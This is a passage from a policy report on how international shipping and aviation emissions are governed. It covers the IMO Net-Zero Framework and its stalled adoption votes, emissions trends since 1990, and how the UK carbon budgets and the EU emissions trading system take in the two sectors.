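The 2023 strategy is much stricter, but neither strategy binds a country or a ship. Governments adopted both as resolutions of the IMO's Marine Environment Protection Committee and gave no country a share of the reductions. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, describes the 2030 and 2040 figures as "indicative checkpoints". If emissions in 2030 are higher than in 2008, no government will have broken a rule. The efficiency rules, however, are binding, and countries that are parties to Annex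 VI must apply them to ships on their registers and can inspect foreign ships in their ports.

Shipping could also meet the efficiency target but miss the emissions target. A 40 per cent cut in carbon intensity from 2008 levels cuts emissions by at least 20 per cent only if transport work grows by no more than a third over the same period (0.8 ÷ 0.6 = 1.33).

The efficiency target is within reach. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, cites IMO data showing that supply-based intensity in 2025 was 33.1 per cent below 2008. It was 31.0 per cent below in 2023, and at that pace it would be about 38 per cent below by 2030.

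The fuel target looks much further off. Gao puts biofuels at 1.2 per cent of reported marine fuel in 2025. A few days before IMO released that figure, its secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, put all low-carbon fuels at less than 1 per cent, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO chief warns of another six-month delay* (2026). He may have been using older data, but both figures are far below the 5 per cent target.

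### How the Net-Zero Framework would work

The Net-Zero Framework was supposed to turn the 2023 strategy into law. It would regulate the fuel used by ships above 5,000 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume), which produce about 85 per cent of international shipping's emissions. Each year, operators would calculate a ship's fuel intensity, the grams of carbon dioxide equivalent it emits per megajoule of energy. The calculation is "well-to-wake", meaning it includes emissions from extracting and making the fuel, so a fuel that burns cleanly would not comply if producing it emitted too much.

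Each ship would have two targets, set as percentages below a 2008 average of 93.3 grams per megajoule. The direct compliance target would start 17 per cent below that average in 2028, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *The International Maritime Organization Net-Zero Framework* (2025). The base target would start 4 per cent below. Both would tighten every year, reaching 43 and 30 per cent below respectively in 2035.

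A ship above its direct compliance target would have to buy remedial units from a new IMO fund to cover the excess. *ΙΜΟ* (2026), in the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports prices from 100 to 380 dollars a tonne. The lower price would apply to emissions between the direct compliance target and the base target, and the higher one to anything above the base target. Ships below the direct compliance target would earn surplus units, which they could save or transfer to other ships.

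A hypothetical ship burns 20,000 tonnes of oil in 2028, containing about 800 million megajoules of energy. If its emissions intensity exactly matches the 2008 average, it emits 74,640 tonnes of CO2 equivalent over the fuel's life cycle.

- The direct compliance target is 93.3 × 0.83 = 77.4 grams and the base target is 93.3 × 0.96 = 89.6 grams.
- Between the two targets lie 12.1 grams per megajoule, or 9,703 tonnes. At 100 dollars each they cost 0.97 million dollars.
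- Above the base target lie another 3.7 grams per megajoule, or 2,986 tonnes. At 380 dollars each they cost 1.13 million dollars.

The bill is 2.1 million dollars, or about 28 dollars per tonne of the ship's total emissions. On the same basis, the example airline would pay about 2 dollars per tonne under CORSIA for 2024.

Even so, the charge would not at first make owners change fuel. It comes to 2.63 dollars per gigajoule (1,000 megajoules). Cyprus Mail gives the October 2026 prices in Singapore as 22.78 dollars per gigajoule for ordinary fuel oil and 27 dollars for a blend with 24 per cent biofuel. The blend costs 4.22 dollars more, so paying the charge would be cheaper even if the blend avoided all of it. If remedial unit prices stayed the same, the same ship's charge in 2035 would be 11.85 dollars per gigajoule, and the blend would start to look attractive.

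Sustainable methanol costs 48.47 dollars per gigajoule, 25.69 more than fuel oil. Whether it is worth using depends on the price of surplus units. In 2028, a ship running on methanol that emitted 15 grams per megajoule would earn surplus units for 62.4 kilograms of emissions per gigajoule. These would be worth at most 23.7 dollars, because buyers could get remedial units for 380 dollars a tonne. Adding the avoided charge of 2.63 dollars gives 26.3, just enough to cover the extra cost. If surplus units were plentiful, their price would be lower. This is one reason the framework also promises rewards from the fund for fuels below 19.0 grams per megajoule, though governments had not settled how large the rewards would be.

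The fund would also pay for research, training and new infrastructure in developing countries, and for reducing the effects on small island states and the poorest countries. Since every ship would pay the same price, this arrangement is the kind of compromise Yang sought between equal treatment and differentiated responsibility.

The framework does not need an allocation rule, because the charge falls on the ship and no country's national total changes. It also does not need a cap on total emissions. IMO (2025) called it the first scheme to combine "mandatory emissions limits" with pricing across a whole industry, but the limits apply to emissions per megajoule of fuel energy. A company that doubled its fleet and its fuel use would owe twice as much without breaking any rule. Total emissions would fall only if the price and the tightening targets made fuel cleaner faster than trade grew.

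### How an amendment becomes law

The framework would be a new chapter of Annex VI, so it has to follow MARPOL's amendment procedure, which IMO describes in its questions and answers on the framework.

1. The committee approves a draft by a simple majority of members present and voting, and IMO circulates it for at least six months.
2. The parties to Annex VI adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Abstentions do not count.
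3. A waiting period of at least ten months begins. The amendment fails if a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
4. Otherwise it enters into force six months later for every party that has not objected.

Under this procedure, called tacit acceptance, a government that says nothing counts as having agreed. Treaty changes used to need explicit acceptance, meaning governments had to ratify each one. A set of amendments to IMO's safety convention, dating from 1966 to 1973, never took effect because too few governments ratified them, according to the Mærsk Mc-Kinney Møller Center for Zero Carbon Shipping's *How the IMO Process Works for the NZF*.

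The two ways of blocking favour different countries. Global Maritime Forum's *A guide to the IMO's Net-Zero Framework* (2026) counts 111 parties to Annex VI, with about 97 per cent of world tonnage, so 37 objections would be enough, however small the objectors' fleets. A few countries with large ship registers could meet the tonnage test. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands have somewhat under half of the world's tonnage combined. They might not act together, since Liberia opposed the framework in 2025 and the Marshall Islands has campaigned for years for a charge on ships' emissions.

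An objecting government escapes the amendment only for its own ships in its own waters. Under the principle of no more favourable treatment, a ship from an objecting country would still face the rules in Rotterdam. This is probably part of why opponents wanted to stop the framework before adoption rather than rely on objecting afterwards.

### The votes, from April 2025 to December 2026

IMO normally decides by consensus, but in April 2025 the committee voted on the draft. The Mærsk center counts 63 states in favour, 16 against and 24 abstaining, with 15 eligible states absent. The United States did not attend. The 63 made up about four-fifths of the votes cast for or against, a larger share than adoption would need, although states that are not parties to Annex VI cannot vote on adoption. IMO's *Report of the Marine Environment Protection Committee on its eighty-third session* (2025) lists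 the decision as approval "with a view to circulation", so governments had agreed only to circulate the text. Even then, BIMCO found the support unimpressive because many states with strong views had abstained.

The adoption session opened in London on 14 October 2025. The American government had threatened tariffs and port charges, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025). It had also threatened countries that backed the fee with sanctions and visa restrictions, according to WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026), an Associated Press report. The day before the final vote, President Trump wrote that the United States would not adhere to the framework in "any way, shape, or form". Singapore proposed a one-year delay, Saudi Arabia asked for a vote on it, and the delay won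 by 57 to 49 with 21 abstentions, according to the trade news site Ship & Bunker. IMO (2025) confirmed the adjournment.

Even if all 49 states that opposed the delay had voted to adopt, they would have made up only 46 per cent of those voting, well short of the two-thirds needed. The Maritime Executive reports that supporters feared a narrow win would lead states with more than half the tonnage to object. Cyprus, Greece and Malta, which have large fleets, had threatened to break with the rest of the EU.

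American pressure clearly mattered, but *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*, an account by London university researchers in India Shipping News, argues that American and Saudi pressure did not fully explain the change since April. Another cause was a dispute over procedure. Many states wanted the framework to require explicit acceptance, which BIMCO says would have delayed it for an uncertain time, perhaps forever. The committee adjourned before voting on this, so the usual procedure still stands.

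At the next session, from 27 April to 1 May 2026, governments did not vote. Based on speeches, Datamar News' *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* counted 55 countries in support and 51 that wanted to reopen or weaken the text. That total exceeds the "nearly 100" delegations that spoke according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026), so the tally shows little more than an even split. The committee set up a working group and scheduled two rounds of talks. Schuler's *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (2026) reported that the draft came through the September round largely intact. The November round drew nearly 1,400 registered participants and settled none of the main disputes.

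IMO had reserved 4 December 2026 for reconvening the adjourned session. Instead it extended the regular meeting over that day, as PortNews (2026) reported, and the session closed without a vote on adoption. Dominguez said that forcing a decision through at the expense of unity would complicate the later work on guidelines, certification and enforcement. His concern is reasonable, because governments would have to enforce the rules themselves and the Mærsk center counts about sixteen guidelines still to write or revise. But IMO can outvote a few opponents, and it gives up this advantage over the climate conferences if it waits for consensus.

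Governments agreed on an outline for a new text, but it is weaker than the draft. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), ships would at first have one target, which would split into two at an unspecified date, and the outline gives no new figures. It also contains a proposal from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq to let companies invest in clean-shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. The owner of the ship in the example might then put 2.1 million dollars into a fuel depot and earn a return, so missing the target could be profitable. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would be the last to benefit from such investments.

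Talks resume in April 2027, with another key meeting in October 2027, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026), a Reuters report. The outline leaves little slack, with the rules entering into force in 2029 and the first compliance period starting on 1 January 2030. If the committee approved a new text in April 2027 and circulated it for six months, it could adopt the text in October, and the minimum of sixteen months would then end in February 2029.

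### Objections and replies

Trump called the framework a tax on American consumers. IMO replies that a tax would apply one rate to all emissions and go to national treasuries, whereas ships would pay only above a threshold, and the money would go to a fund for shipping. IMO is right about the design, but the difference would matter less to the ship in the example, which could avoid the payment in 2028 only by buying more expensive fuel. The charge would add about 12 per cent to its fuel bill, and the buyers of its cargo would pay some of that. The committee agreed to study the effect on food prices.

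In its March 2026 submission, as summarised by the National Law Review (2026), the United States called for an end to work on the framework, arguing that it would promote expensive and unavailable fuels and undermine existing fleets. The United States prefers a voluntary reward scheme that would include liquefied natural gas. Oil producers including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates asked for realistic timetables and no punitive measures. These countries sell oil and gas and have an obvious interest in the outcome, but they are right that the fuels the framework would promote are in short supply.

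Supporters answer that the fuels are scarce because nobody has a reason to build the plants. The International Chamber of Shipping, the shipowners' main body, says that owners and fuel producers need certainty before they invest billions. The price figures above support this, at least for methanol, which no owner would buy at more than twice the price of oil without some payment. A voluntary reward could in principle provide that payment, but someone would have to fund it, and a charge on dirtier ships is a ready source of money.

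Some opponents also doubted that MARPOL, a pollution treaty, could create a fund. According to BIMCO, IMO's lawyers advised that it could if the parties so decided. That answers the legal question, but the parties disagree politically about whether to create one.

Pacific island states had asked for a flat levy on all emissions and accepted the framework as a compromise. After the December session, Simon Kofe of Tuvalu said his country might take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, and Tonga warned that the new outline only postpones the main disagreements.

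Many shipowners want an agreement because they have to choose engines now for large ships that last about 25 years. A ship that enters service in 2029 will probably still be sailing in the early 2050s. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again* (Schuler, 2026) reported that a coalition of 107 shipping organisations urged governments before the December meeting to agree on a workable global framework.

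## Emissions growth since 1990 and how much the accounting explains

Emissions from international aviation and shipping have roughly doubled since 1990, while the national totals of industrialised countries have fallen. This contrast is the main reason to think that excluding these emissions from national totals did harm, but it is weak evidence if they would have grown almost as fast had they been included.

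### The trend since 1990

The table shows fossil carbon dioxide emissions in million tonnes, taken from EDGAR's *2025 report* (2025). EDGAR, the European Commission's emissions database, uses the same method to estimate emissions for every country and for aviation and shipping. The Annex I row is the sum of EDGAR's figures for the industrialised countries, including the United States.

| | 1990 | 2005 | 2024 | Change 1990–2024 | Average per year |
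|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International aviation | 261 | 429 | 614 | +136% | +2.6% |
| International shipping | 371 | 573 | 698 | +88% | +1.9% |
| Annex I national totals | 14,843 | 14,911 | 12,071 | −19% | −0.6% |
| Other national totals | 7,185 | 14,104 | 26,249 | +265% | +3.9% |
| World | 22,660 | 30,016 | 39,633 | +75% | +1.7% |

The yearly averages come from the first and last years. For aviation, over 34 years:

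(614 ÷ 261)^(1/34) − 1 ≈ 2.6 per cent

Combined emissions from the two sectors grew from 632 to 1,312 million tonnes, more than Japan and the United Kingdom emit together. Their share of world emissions rose only from 2.8 to 3.3 per cent, because emissions elsewhere were also growing. EDGAR's 1990 figures for both sectors are close to van Velzen and Wit's.

Aviation emissions are still growing quickly. CICERO (2025), a Norwegian climate research centre, projected that they would rise 6.8 per cent in 2025 because of passenger demand and a recovery in air cargo. On EDGAR's figures, that would bring them to about 656 million tonnes. CICERO expected no growth in shipping emissions, and Climate TRACE (2026), a coalition that makes its own emission estimates, reported that they fell in the first half of 2026.

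The table also shows that counting emissions in a national total doesn't hold them down by itself. Developing countries have always counted their power stations and factories, and their emissions grew much faster than those of ships and aircraft. These countries had no Kyoto limits, so excluding international shipping and aviation from national totals could have made a difference mainly in countries that did.

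In UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2022* (2025), the last edition to include American figures, the aviation bunker emissions of Annex I Parties rose by 79.7 per cent, but their shipping bunker emissions fell by 2.8 per cent. World shipping emissions were 92 per cent above their 1990 level by 2023, according to EDGAR. If emissions are counted where ships buy their fuel, the net growth in shipping came from countries without Kyoto targets. Some of that growth may come from ships refuelling in Asia instead of Europe.

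### Domestic transport as a comparison

Domestic flights and voyages burn the same fuels as international ones, but countries have always counted domestic emissions in their national totals. If counting restrains emissions, domestic emissions should have grown more slowly than international ones.

The broadest comparison is with all domestic transport, which is mostly road traffic and is included in national totals. In the Annex I countries, its emissions grew by 11.4 per cent between 1990 and 2022, while total emissions fell by 19.5 per cent. The UNFCCC compilation for 2024, which does not include the United States, has the same pattern. Transport emissions rose by 7.6 per cent, while emissions fell by 34.0 per cent from energy industries and by 43.1 per cent from manufacturing and construction.

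It still did much better than international aviation. If the Annex I countries' aviation bunkers had grown by 11.4 per cent instead of 79.7, their emissions in 2022 would have been 38 per cent lower (1.114 ÷ 1.797 = 0.62). This is a high estimate of the exclusion's effect, because it attributes the whole difference between flying and driving to the accounting. But aviation was recovering from the pandemic in 2022, when these emissions rose by 47.0 per cent, so the gap was probably wider in a normal year. The same comparison for shipping gives the opposite result, since the excluded emissions fell and the included ones rose.

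Domestic flights are a closer match. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency reprints figures for the 1990s that governments sent to the UNFCCC. The table compares them with EDGAR's national totals, in million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| | Domestic flights 1990 | Domestic flights 1999 | Change | National total, 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 127.5 | 148.3 | +16% | +19% |
| Spain | 4.4 | 4.8 | +10% | +35% |
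| United Kingdom | 2.2 | 2.8 | +31% | −5% |
| Sweden | 0.8 | 0.8 | −3% | +1% |

World emissions from international flights grew by 36 per cent between 1990 and 2000, faster than those from domestic flights in any of these four countries. But Kyoto's limits applied only from 2008, so the slower growth in domestic flight emissions in the 1990s must have had mostly other causes. The Spanish figures are also suspect, because they drop from 4.9 million tonnes in 1992 to 1.7 million in 1993 and then climb back, which looks more like a change in how officials classified fuel than a collapse in flying.

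By a rough estimate, worldwide emissions from domestic flights grew by about half between 1990 and 2015, while those from international flights doubled. The climate secretariat's 1990 figure of 435 million tonnes included domestic flights. Subtracting van Velzen and Wit's 243 million for international flights leaves about 192 million, or 44 per cent, for domestic ones. Rayner (2021), in *Taking the slow route to decarbonisation*, a study of how governments regulate aviation and shipping, puts the domestic share at around 35 per cent, citing work from 2016. Combined with EDGAR's international figure for 2015, that share implies about 289 million tonnes from domestic flights.

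The accounting can't explain all of that gap either. Two-thirds of domestic aviation emissions in 1990 came from the United States, where flying was already common and had less room to grow. Governments can also tax fuel for domestic flights, trains compete with many of them, and an airline can't move a flight from Madrid to Barcelona to a foreign hub. Each of these factors would slow the growth of domestic flights even if national totals excluded their emissions.

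The comparison could understate the effect because British domestic flights made up only about 0.4 per cent of the country's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, so a minister trying to meet a target could safely have ignored them. International flights on fuel sold in Britain would have been harder to ignore, since they would have added about 3 per cent that year on van Velzen and Wit's estimate.

Domestic shipping is a poor test, because of the doubtful split between domestic and international fuel that the UNFCCC found in 2005.

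### Demand, fuels, taxes and hubs

Demand explains a large part of the growth. According to Rayner, ships carried 2.6 billion tonnes of cargo in 1970 and 9.5 billion in 2013. In aviation, the pandemic was close to an experiment on demand, because the accounting rule stayed the same throughout. International emissions were 45 per cent below their 2015 level in 2020 and 6 per cent above it by 2023. Wars also affect emissions. Ships on the voyages that the EU monitors emitted a record 144.9 million tonnes in 2024, which the Council of the EU attributes to the Red Sea crisis, when many ships took the longer route round Africa. According to EDGAR, world shipping emissions fell by 2 per cent that year, so the detours may have raised emissions mainly on European routes.

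The lack of substitutes for kerosene is a strong explanation for the growth in aviation emissions. Rayner reports that sustainable fuel made up 0.1 per cent of aviation fuel and cost about three times as much as ordinary fuel. Aircraft last 30 years on average, and about 80 per cent of aviation emissions come from flights of more than 1,500 kilometres, where trains can seldom compete. These figures date from before the pandemic, but they apply to most of the period since 1990.

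Shipping had easier ways to cut emissions. Rayner cites an estimate that slower sailing could cut them by around a third with little economic effect on distant exporters. Some shipowners had little reason to invest in efficiency, because the company that hires a ship often pays for the fuel and would get the savings. A government can correct this with a rule, so the lack of a government responsible for these emissions plausibly made them higher, at least until the IMO adopted its efficiency rules in 2011.

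Untaxed fuel made flying cheaper. Bruegel reports that flying emits about five times as much per passenger-kilometre as taking the train, yet cost less than the train in 70 per cent of European cases. It calculates that a carbon price of 50 euros a tonne could add about 100 euros, or 16 per cent, to a return ticket from Berlin to New York. If passengers then flew 16 per cent less, which is only an assumption, the saving would cancel about seven years of emissions growth at the average rate since 1990. The tax exemption is decades older than the climate treaties, so it was not created by leaving aviation emissions out of national totals. That exclusion may have helped to preserve the exemption, because no government needed the emission cuts badly enough to renegotiate its aviation agreements.

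Competition between hubs would have limited the effect of including these emissions in national totals. Rayner notes that if one airport required cleaner fuel, airlines might route flights through another. A country that had to count its bunker sales could also have met its target by pushing ships and aircraft to refuel abroad, without reducing global emissions.

### Shares of the carbon budget

A carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit with a stated probability of keeping warming below a given limit. UC Davis' *Fossil Fuel CO2 Emissions Hit Record High in 2025* puts the remaining budget for 1.5 °C at 170 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) projected emissions that year of 38.1 billion tonnes from fossil fuels and 4.1 billion from land-use change. At that rate the budget would last about four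 years. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, likewise expect the world to exhaust it by 2029, at 50 per cent likelihood.

The share that aviation and shipping take depends mostly on the period and on what one assumes about growth. These are illustrations with EDGAR's figures, not forecasts:

- If the budget runs out after four years, the two sectors will have used about 5.4 billion tonnes, or 3 per cent of it.
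- If their emissions stay at the 2024 level until 2050, they will emit 33 billion tonnes, equal to 19 per cent of the budget.
- If each sector keeps growing at its average rate since 1990, they will emit 45 billion tonnes by 2050, equal to 26 per cent.

Rayner cites a 2015 study as claiming that aviation and shipping could take up as much as 40 per cent of a 2 °C budget by mid-century. The figure probably means 40 per cent of the emissions that a 2 °C path would still allow in a year around 2050, because the cumulative 2 °C budget is much larger than the one for 1.5 °C and the two sectors could hardly use 40 per cent of it. The projection assumes high growth in traffic, and it predates the pandemic, CORSIA and both of IMO's strategies.

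Bruegel's paper gives shipping a 1.5 °C budget of 12 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and warns that the sector could use this up as early as 2032, even if it meets the targets in the IMO's 2023 strategy. This estimate depends on a judgement about what share of the world's budget shipping should get, and no treaty has set that share.

Transport & Environment's *State of European Transport 2026* (2026) projects that aviation and shipping will account for half of Europe's transport emissions by 2050 if their growth continues unabated. Part of that increase in share would come from road vehicles getting cleaner. As other emissions fall, leaving planes and ships out of national totals omits a larger share of emissions, even if their own emissions stay flat.

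### What the exclusion caused and what it hid

Excluding aviation and shipping emissions from national totals had little or nothing to do with the growth of world trade, the price of clean aviation fuel or ships' detours round Africa. It also cannot explain the growth in fuel sales by countries without Kyoto targets, because including those sales in their national totals would not have limited them. The growth in these countries' sales accounts for most of the growth in shipping emissions measured by fuel sales.

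Excluding international transport made the industrialised countries' record look better. Their national totals fell by 19 per cent between 1990 and 2024, according to EDGAR. If all the world's international transport emissions had been added to those totals, the fall would have been 13.5 per cent. No proposed rule would assign them all of these emissions, so the exclusion improved the group's figure by less than about 5.5 percentage points. The effect was far larger for countries with a large fuel port, such as the Netherlands.

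The extra growth caused by the exclusion is the hardest part to judge. The case for an effect is strongest for aviation in countries with targets, where a comparison with domestic transport attributes 38 per cent of 2022 emissions to the exclusion. That is a generous estimate, and the real figure is probably well below it. Governments left these emissions out partly because they had few means of controlling them, so some of the poor record reflects that difficulty rather than the exclusion.

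Kyoto's trading rules would also have softened the effect of including bunker emissions in national totals. Russia's limit equalled its 1990 emissions, and in 2005 its carbon dioxide emissions were 697 million tonnes below that level. Global bunker emissions had grown by only 370 million tonnes since 1990. Transport & Environment's *UNFCCC must include aviation and shipping emissions in measures on climate change*, a briefing for the Copenhagen conference, called adding aviation to Annex I totals "straightforward" as an accounting measure. That was fair about the accounting, but a country that exceeded its limit because of its airports could have bought some of Russia's cheap unused allowance instead of reducing flights.

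Leaving these emissions out of national totals probably had some effect on their growth. Governments with targets that covered them would have had a reason to press ICAO for something stricter than offsets, and to push for efficiency rules for ships before 2011. For aviation, it seems reasonable to guess that the effect was closer to a tenth than a third of industrialised countries' emissions, but the figures give no basis for a guess about shipping. The effect of the delay is also still growing, because aircraft and ships that companies ordered while no government had to answer for their emissions will be in service for decades.

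## How the United Kingdom and the European Union brought the sectors under their own caps

The climate treaties do not stop a government from limiting emissions that it reports only as a memo item. Britain has left room for international flights and voyages in its legal emission limits since it first set them, and it will count these emissions within the limits from 2033. The EU brought flights into its carbon market in 2012 and ships in 2024. Both needed a rule for allocating emissions, and they chose different ones.

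### Headroom in the British budgets

The *Climate Change Act 2008* gave Britain a legally binding target for 2050 and a series of carbon budgets, each a limit on the country's emissions over five years. Section 30 keeps international aviation and shipping out of both unless ministers make regulations to include them. However, Section 10 requires ministers, whenever they set a budget, to take into account the emissions Britain expects to report for the two sectors.

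They did this by leaving headroom, setting the limit for everything else low enough that planes and ships would still fit on the path to the 2050 target. Suppose, with invented figures, that the path allows 100 million tonnes in a certain year and forecasters expect international flights and voyages to emit 10 million. The budget for everything else, such as homes, cars and factories, is then 90 million. If those sources emit 90 million but planes and ships emit 14 million, the government meets its budget even though the country is 4 million tonnes above its path.

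Headroom therefore makes other sectors, such as homes and factories, cut more to make room for aviation, but it sets no limit on airlines. It also depends on an accurate forecast, and the law contains no figure for it because a budget is one number for the whole country. If aviation exceeds its headroom, ministers can tighten the next budget for everyone else or accept the overshoot. Still, headroom kept Britain's long-term plans realistic while governments argued about who was responsible for these emissions, and it needed no other country's consent. A compute treaty could leave room for a pooled facility in the same way.

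The UK's fifth carbon budget, for 2028 to 2032, is the last to exclude emissions from international aviation and shipping. The UK government's *Carbon budgets* puts it at 1,725 million tonnes, or an average of 345 million a year.

### Counting the emissions from 2033

In April 2021 the UK government agreed to include both sectors in the sixth carbon budget, on the advice of its statutory adviser, the Climate Change Committee. The committee had long wanted them in every budget, according to its *Sixth Carbon Budget* (2021). The sixth budget allows 965 million tonnes for 2033 to 2037, or 193 million a year, which is 44 per cent less than the fifth even though it includes the two sectors.

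Parliament approved the budget of 965 million tonnes in 2021, but the law still did not count emissions from international aviation and shipping. McCarthy (2025) confirmed in *Aviation and Shipping*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, that the budget already allowed for these emissions and that the government still had to make regulations under section 30 to include them. In the example above, the limit had risen to 100 million, but the law still counted only homes, cars and factories. Without the regulations, those sectors could have used the allowance meant for planes and ships, and the budget would have been looser than the committee intended.

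The UK government laid draft regulations before Parliament on 14 April 2026, and the House of Lords considered them on 29 June, according to Hansard's *Climate Change Act 2008 (International Aviation and International Shipping) Regulations 2026* (2026). The regulations bring the UK's share of international aviation and shipping emissions into the sixth carbon budget, all later budgets and the 2050 net-zero target. In Beyond The Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Climate* (2026), Katie White told a parliamentary committee that the regulations do not change the level of any target or place new limits or policies on the two sectors.

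The caps change who has to deal with an excess. If planes and ships emit 14 million tonnes in the 2030s when the government had planned for 10, it will have to cut another 4 million elsewhere or miss a legal limit. It could still let aviation grow and seek larger cuts from motorists and farmers. In *UK moves ahead of EU in closing loophole*, Transport & Environment welcomed the 2021 decision but warned that accounting for emissions does not by itself reduce them.

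Britain calculates its share of aviation emissions from fuel sales, the third of the eight options from 1996. According to Bird & Bird's *UK lays draft Carbon Budget Order 2021*, the committee argued that this was no harder than counting other sectors, because Britain already estimates the emissions for the UN, and because airlines rarely carry more fuel than a flight needs. It conceded that fuel sales reflect shipping activity less well.

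Britain has not made the same promise internationally. Its Paris pledge for 2035, to cut emissions by at least 81 per cent from 1990 levels, excludes international aviation, according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Climate change UK policy and regulation*. The government will therefore be accountable for these emissions to Parliament and the British courts, but not to other countries.

### The EU's separate cap for airlines

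The EU's Emissions Trading System (ETS) limits the total emissions of power stations and factories. The EU issues fewer allowances each year, and a company must hand in one for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies can trade allowances, so those that can cut emissions cheaply sell to those with higher costs.

In 2008 the EU decided to add all flights to and from the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, to its emissions trading system. Lawmakers created a separate pot of aviation allowances and gave most of them to airlines free. From 2013 the pot equalled 95 per cent of the sector's average annual emissions in 2004 to 2006. Airlines could hand in either aviation or general allowances, while factories could use only general ones.

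This trade was one-way because national totals excluded international flights. If factories had been able to use aviation allowances, they could have increased emissions that counted under Kyoto in exchange for cuts in emissions that did not.

Suppose the EU issues 1,000 general allowances and 40 aviation allowances, and factories use every allowance they can get. The table shows what happens if airlines need more than 40 allowances and if they need fewer.

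| | Airlines emit 60 | Airlines emit 30, one-way trade | Airlines emit 30, two-way trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| General allowances that airlines buy | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Aviation allowances that factories buy | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Factory emissions | 980 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Total emissions | 1,040 | 1,030 | 1,040 |

In the first column, airlines emit 60 but have only 40 allowances in their pot. They buy the other 20 from factories, which have to cut their emissions by the same amount, so the total stays at 1,040. The separate pot determines how many allowances the sector starts with but doesn't limit its emissions. Airlines could emit 100 if they were willing to outbid factories for another 40 allowances.

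The second column shows how the one-way rule offered protection. If lawmakers gave airlines too many allowances, the surplus stayed within aviation because factories could not use it. The EU dropped the rule from 2021, so factories can now use aviation allowances too.

Airlines needed more allowances than they got. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) puts aviation's net demand for general allowances at 173 million between 2012 and 2023, or about 14 million a year. Sandbag's *Putting a Seat Belt on Allowances*, a brief on the reform, projects 503 million over 2031 to 2040 in one scenario. That ten-year total is more than twice the proposed 2040 cap for the whole system, 243 million tonnes, though companies can also use allowances saved from earlier years.

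An allowance bought from a factory is better evidence of a reduction than most of the credits that airlines can use under CORSIA, because the factory's emissions are measured and limited, and nobody has to guess what it would otherwise have emitted. However, aviation's growth raises the price of allowances for everyone else. Trading also has an odd effect on national inventories. In the first column, the factories' 20 tonnes disappear from national totals, while the airlines' extra 20 tonnes, if they come from international flights, are recorded as memo items.

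### The 2011 ruling and the retreat

Several American airlines and their trade association challenged the scheme before it started. Their case began in the English High Court, which referred it to the EU's Court of Justice. The airlines argued that Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol required Europe to work through ICAO rather than act alone. They also objected that the EU would charge for a whole flight from San Francisco to London, most of which passes over the United States, Canada and the high seas.

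The Court upheld the scheme on 21 December 2011, eleven days before it took effect. It held that airlines could not rely on Article 2.2 because the parties may carry out their Kyoto duties in the manner and at the speed they agree, which made the article too conditional and imprecise. This prevented airlines from using the article to strike down an EU law, but it did not establish that Kyoto allows countries to act alone. On sovereignty, the Court reasoned that the EU may set conditions for aircraft that use its airports, and that the conditions may take account of emissions outside its territory. Faber and colleagues had recommended allocation by route in 2006 partly because governments have this power over airports.

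Opposition continued after the legal victory. The United States and China strongly opposed the scheme, according to Exame's *Nova regra da UE para aviação cobra emissões* (2026), a Brazilian news report. The US Congress passed a law to keep American airlines out of it, as European aviation companies recalled in a 2026 letter on the Avionews site. In 2012 the EU "stopped the clock" and limited the scheme, at first temporarily, to flights within the EEA. It said this would make room for ICAO, which decided the next year to develop the measure that became CORSIA. The threat of a European charge on airlines from all countries probably hastened that decision, although ICAO had been discussing such measures for years.

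The exemption has lasted ever since. The ETS covers flights within the EEA and departures to Switzerland and Britain. Even this limited scope includes emissions reported as memo items, because a flight from Paris to Madrid is international. The EU nevertheless counts flights covered by the ETS towards its Paris Agreement pledge. It found it much easier to cap flights between countries that make laws together than flights to countries that had no say in the rules.

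### Half of each voyage

Shipping joined the ETS in 2024 under a more modest rule. Companies operating ships of at least 5,000 gross tonnage must surrender allowances for all emissions on voyages between two EEA ports and while docked at EEA ports, but for only half of those on voyages between an EEA port and a port elsewhere. The EU phased in this requirement, covering 40 per cent of these emissions for 2024, 70 per cent for 2025 and all of them from 2026. It enlarged the general cap to include shipping instead of creating a separate one, and shipping companies buy the same allowances as other participants.

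The container ship from the earlier examples emits 3,150 tonnes from Rotterdam to New York and another 3,150 from New York to Brazil. The EU counts 1,575 tonnes, half of the first voyage and none of the second. At 60 euros a tonne, the ship's owner would pay 94,500 euros, whatever flag it flies. The Netherlands reports 6,300 tonnes for the same fuel as a memo item. Allocation by the vessel's route would give the Netherlands the same half of the first voyage that the EU counts, and the United States could charge for the other half of that voyage.

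In its 1996 paper, the secretariat had foreseen how ships might get round such a rule. If a ship emits 6,000 tonnes between Singapore and Rotterdam, its owner needs allowances for 3,000. A stop in Morocco, with 600 tonnes still to be emitted, would cut that to 300 if it counted as the start of a new voyage. The EU therefore lists nearby ports where container ships mostly transfer cargo to other ships, and ignores stops there. The Commission's July 2026 proposal would lengthen the list by lowering the required share of transfers in a port's container traffic from 65 to 50 per cent and by including suitably equipped ports within 150 nautical miles of an EU port.

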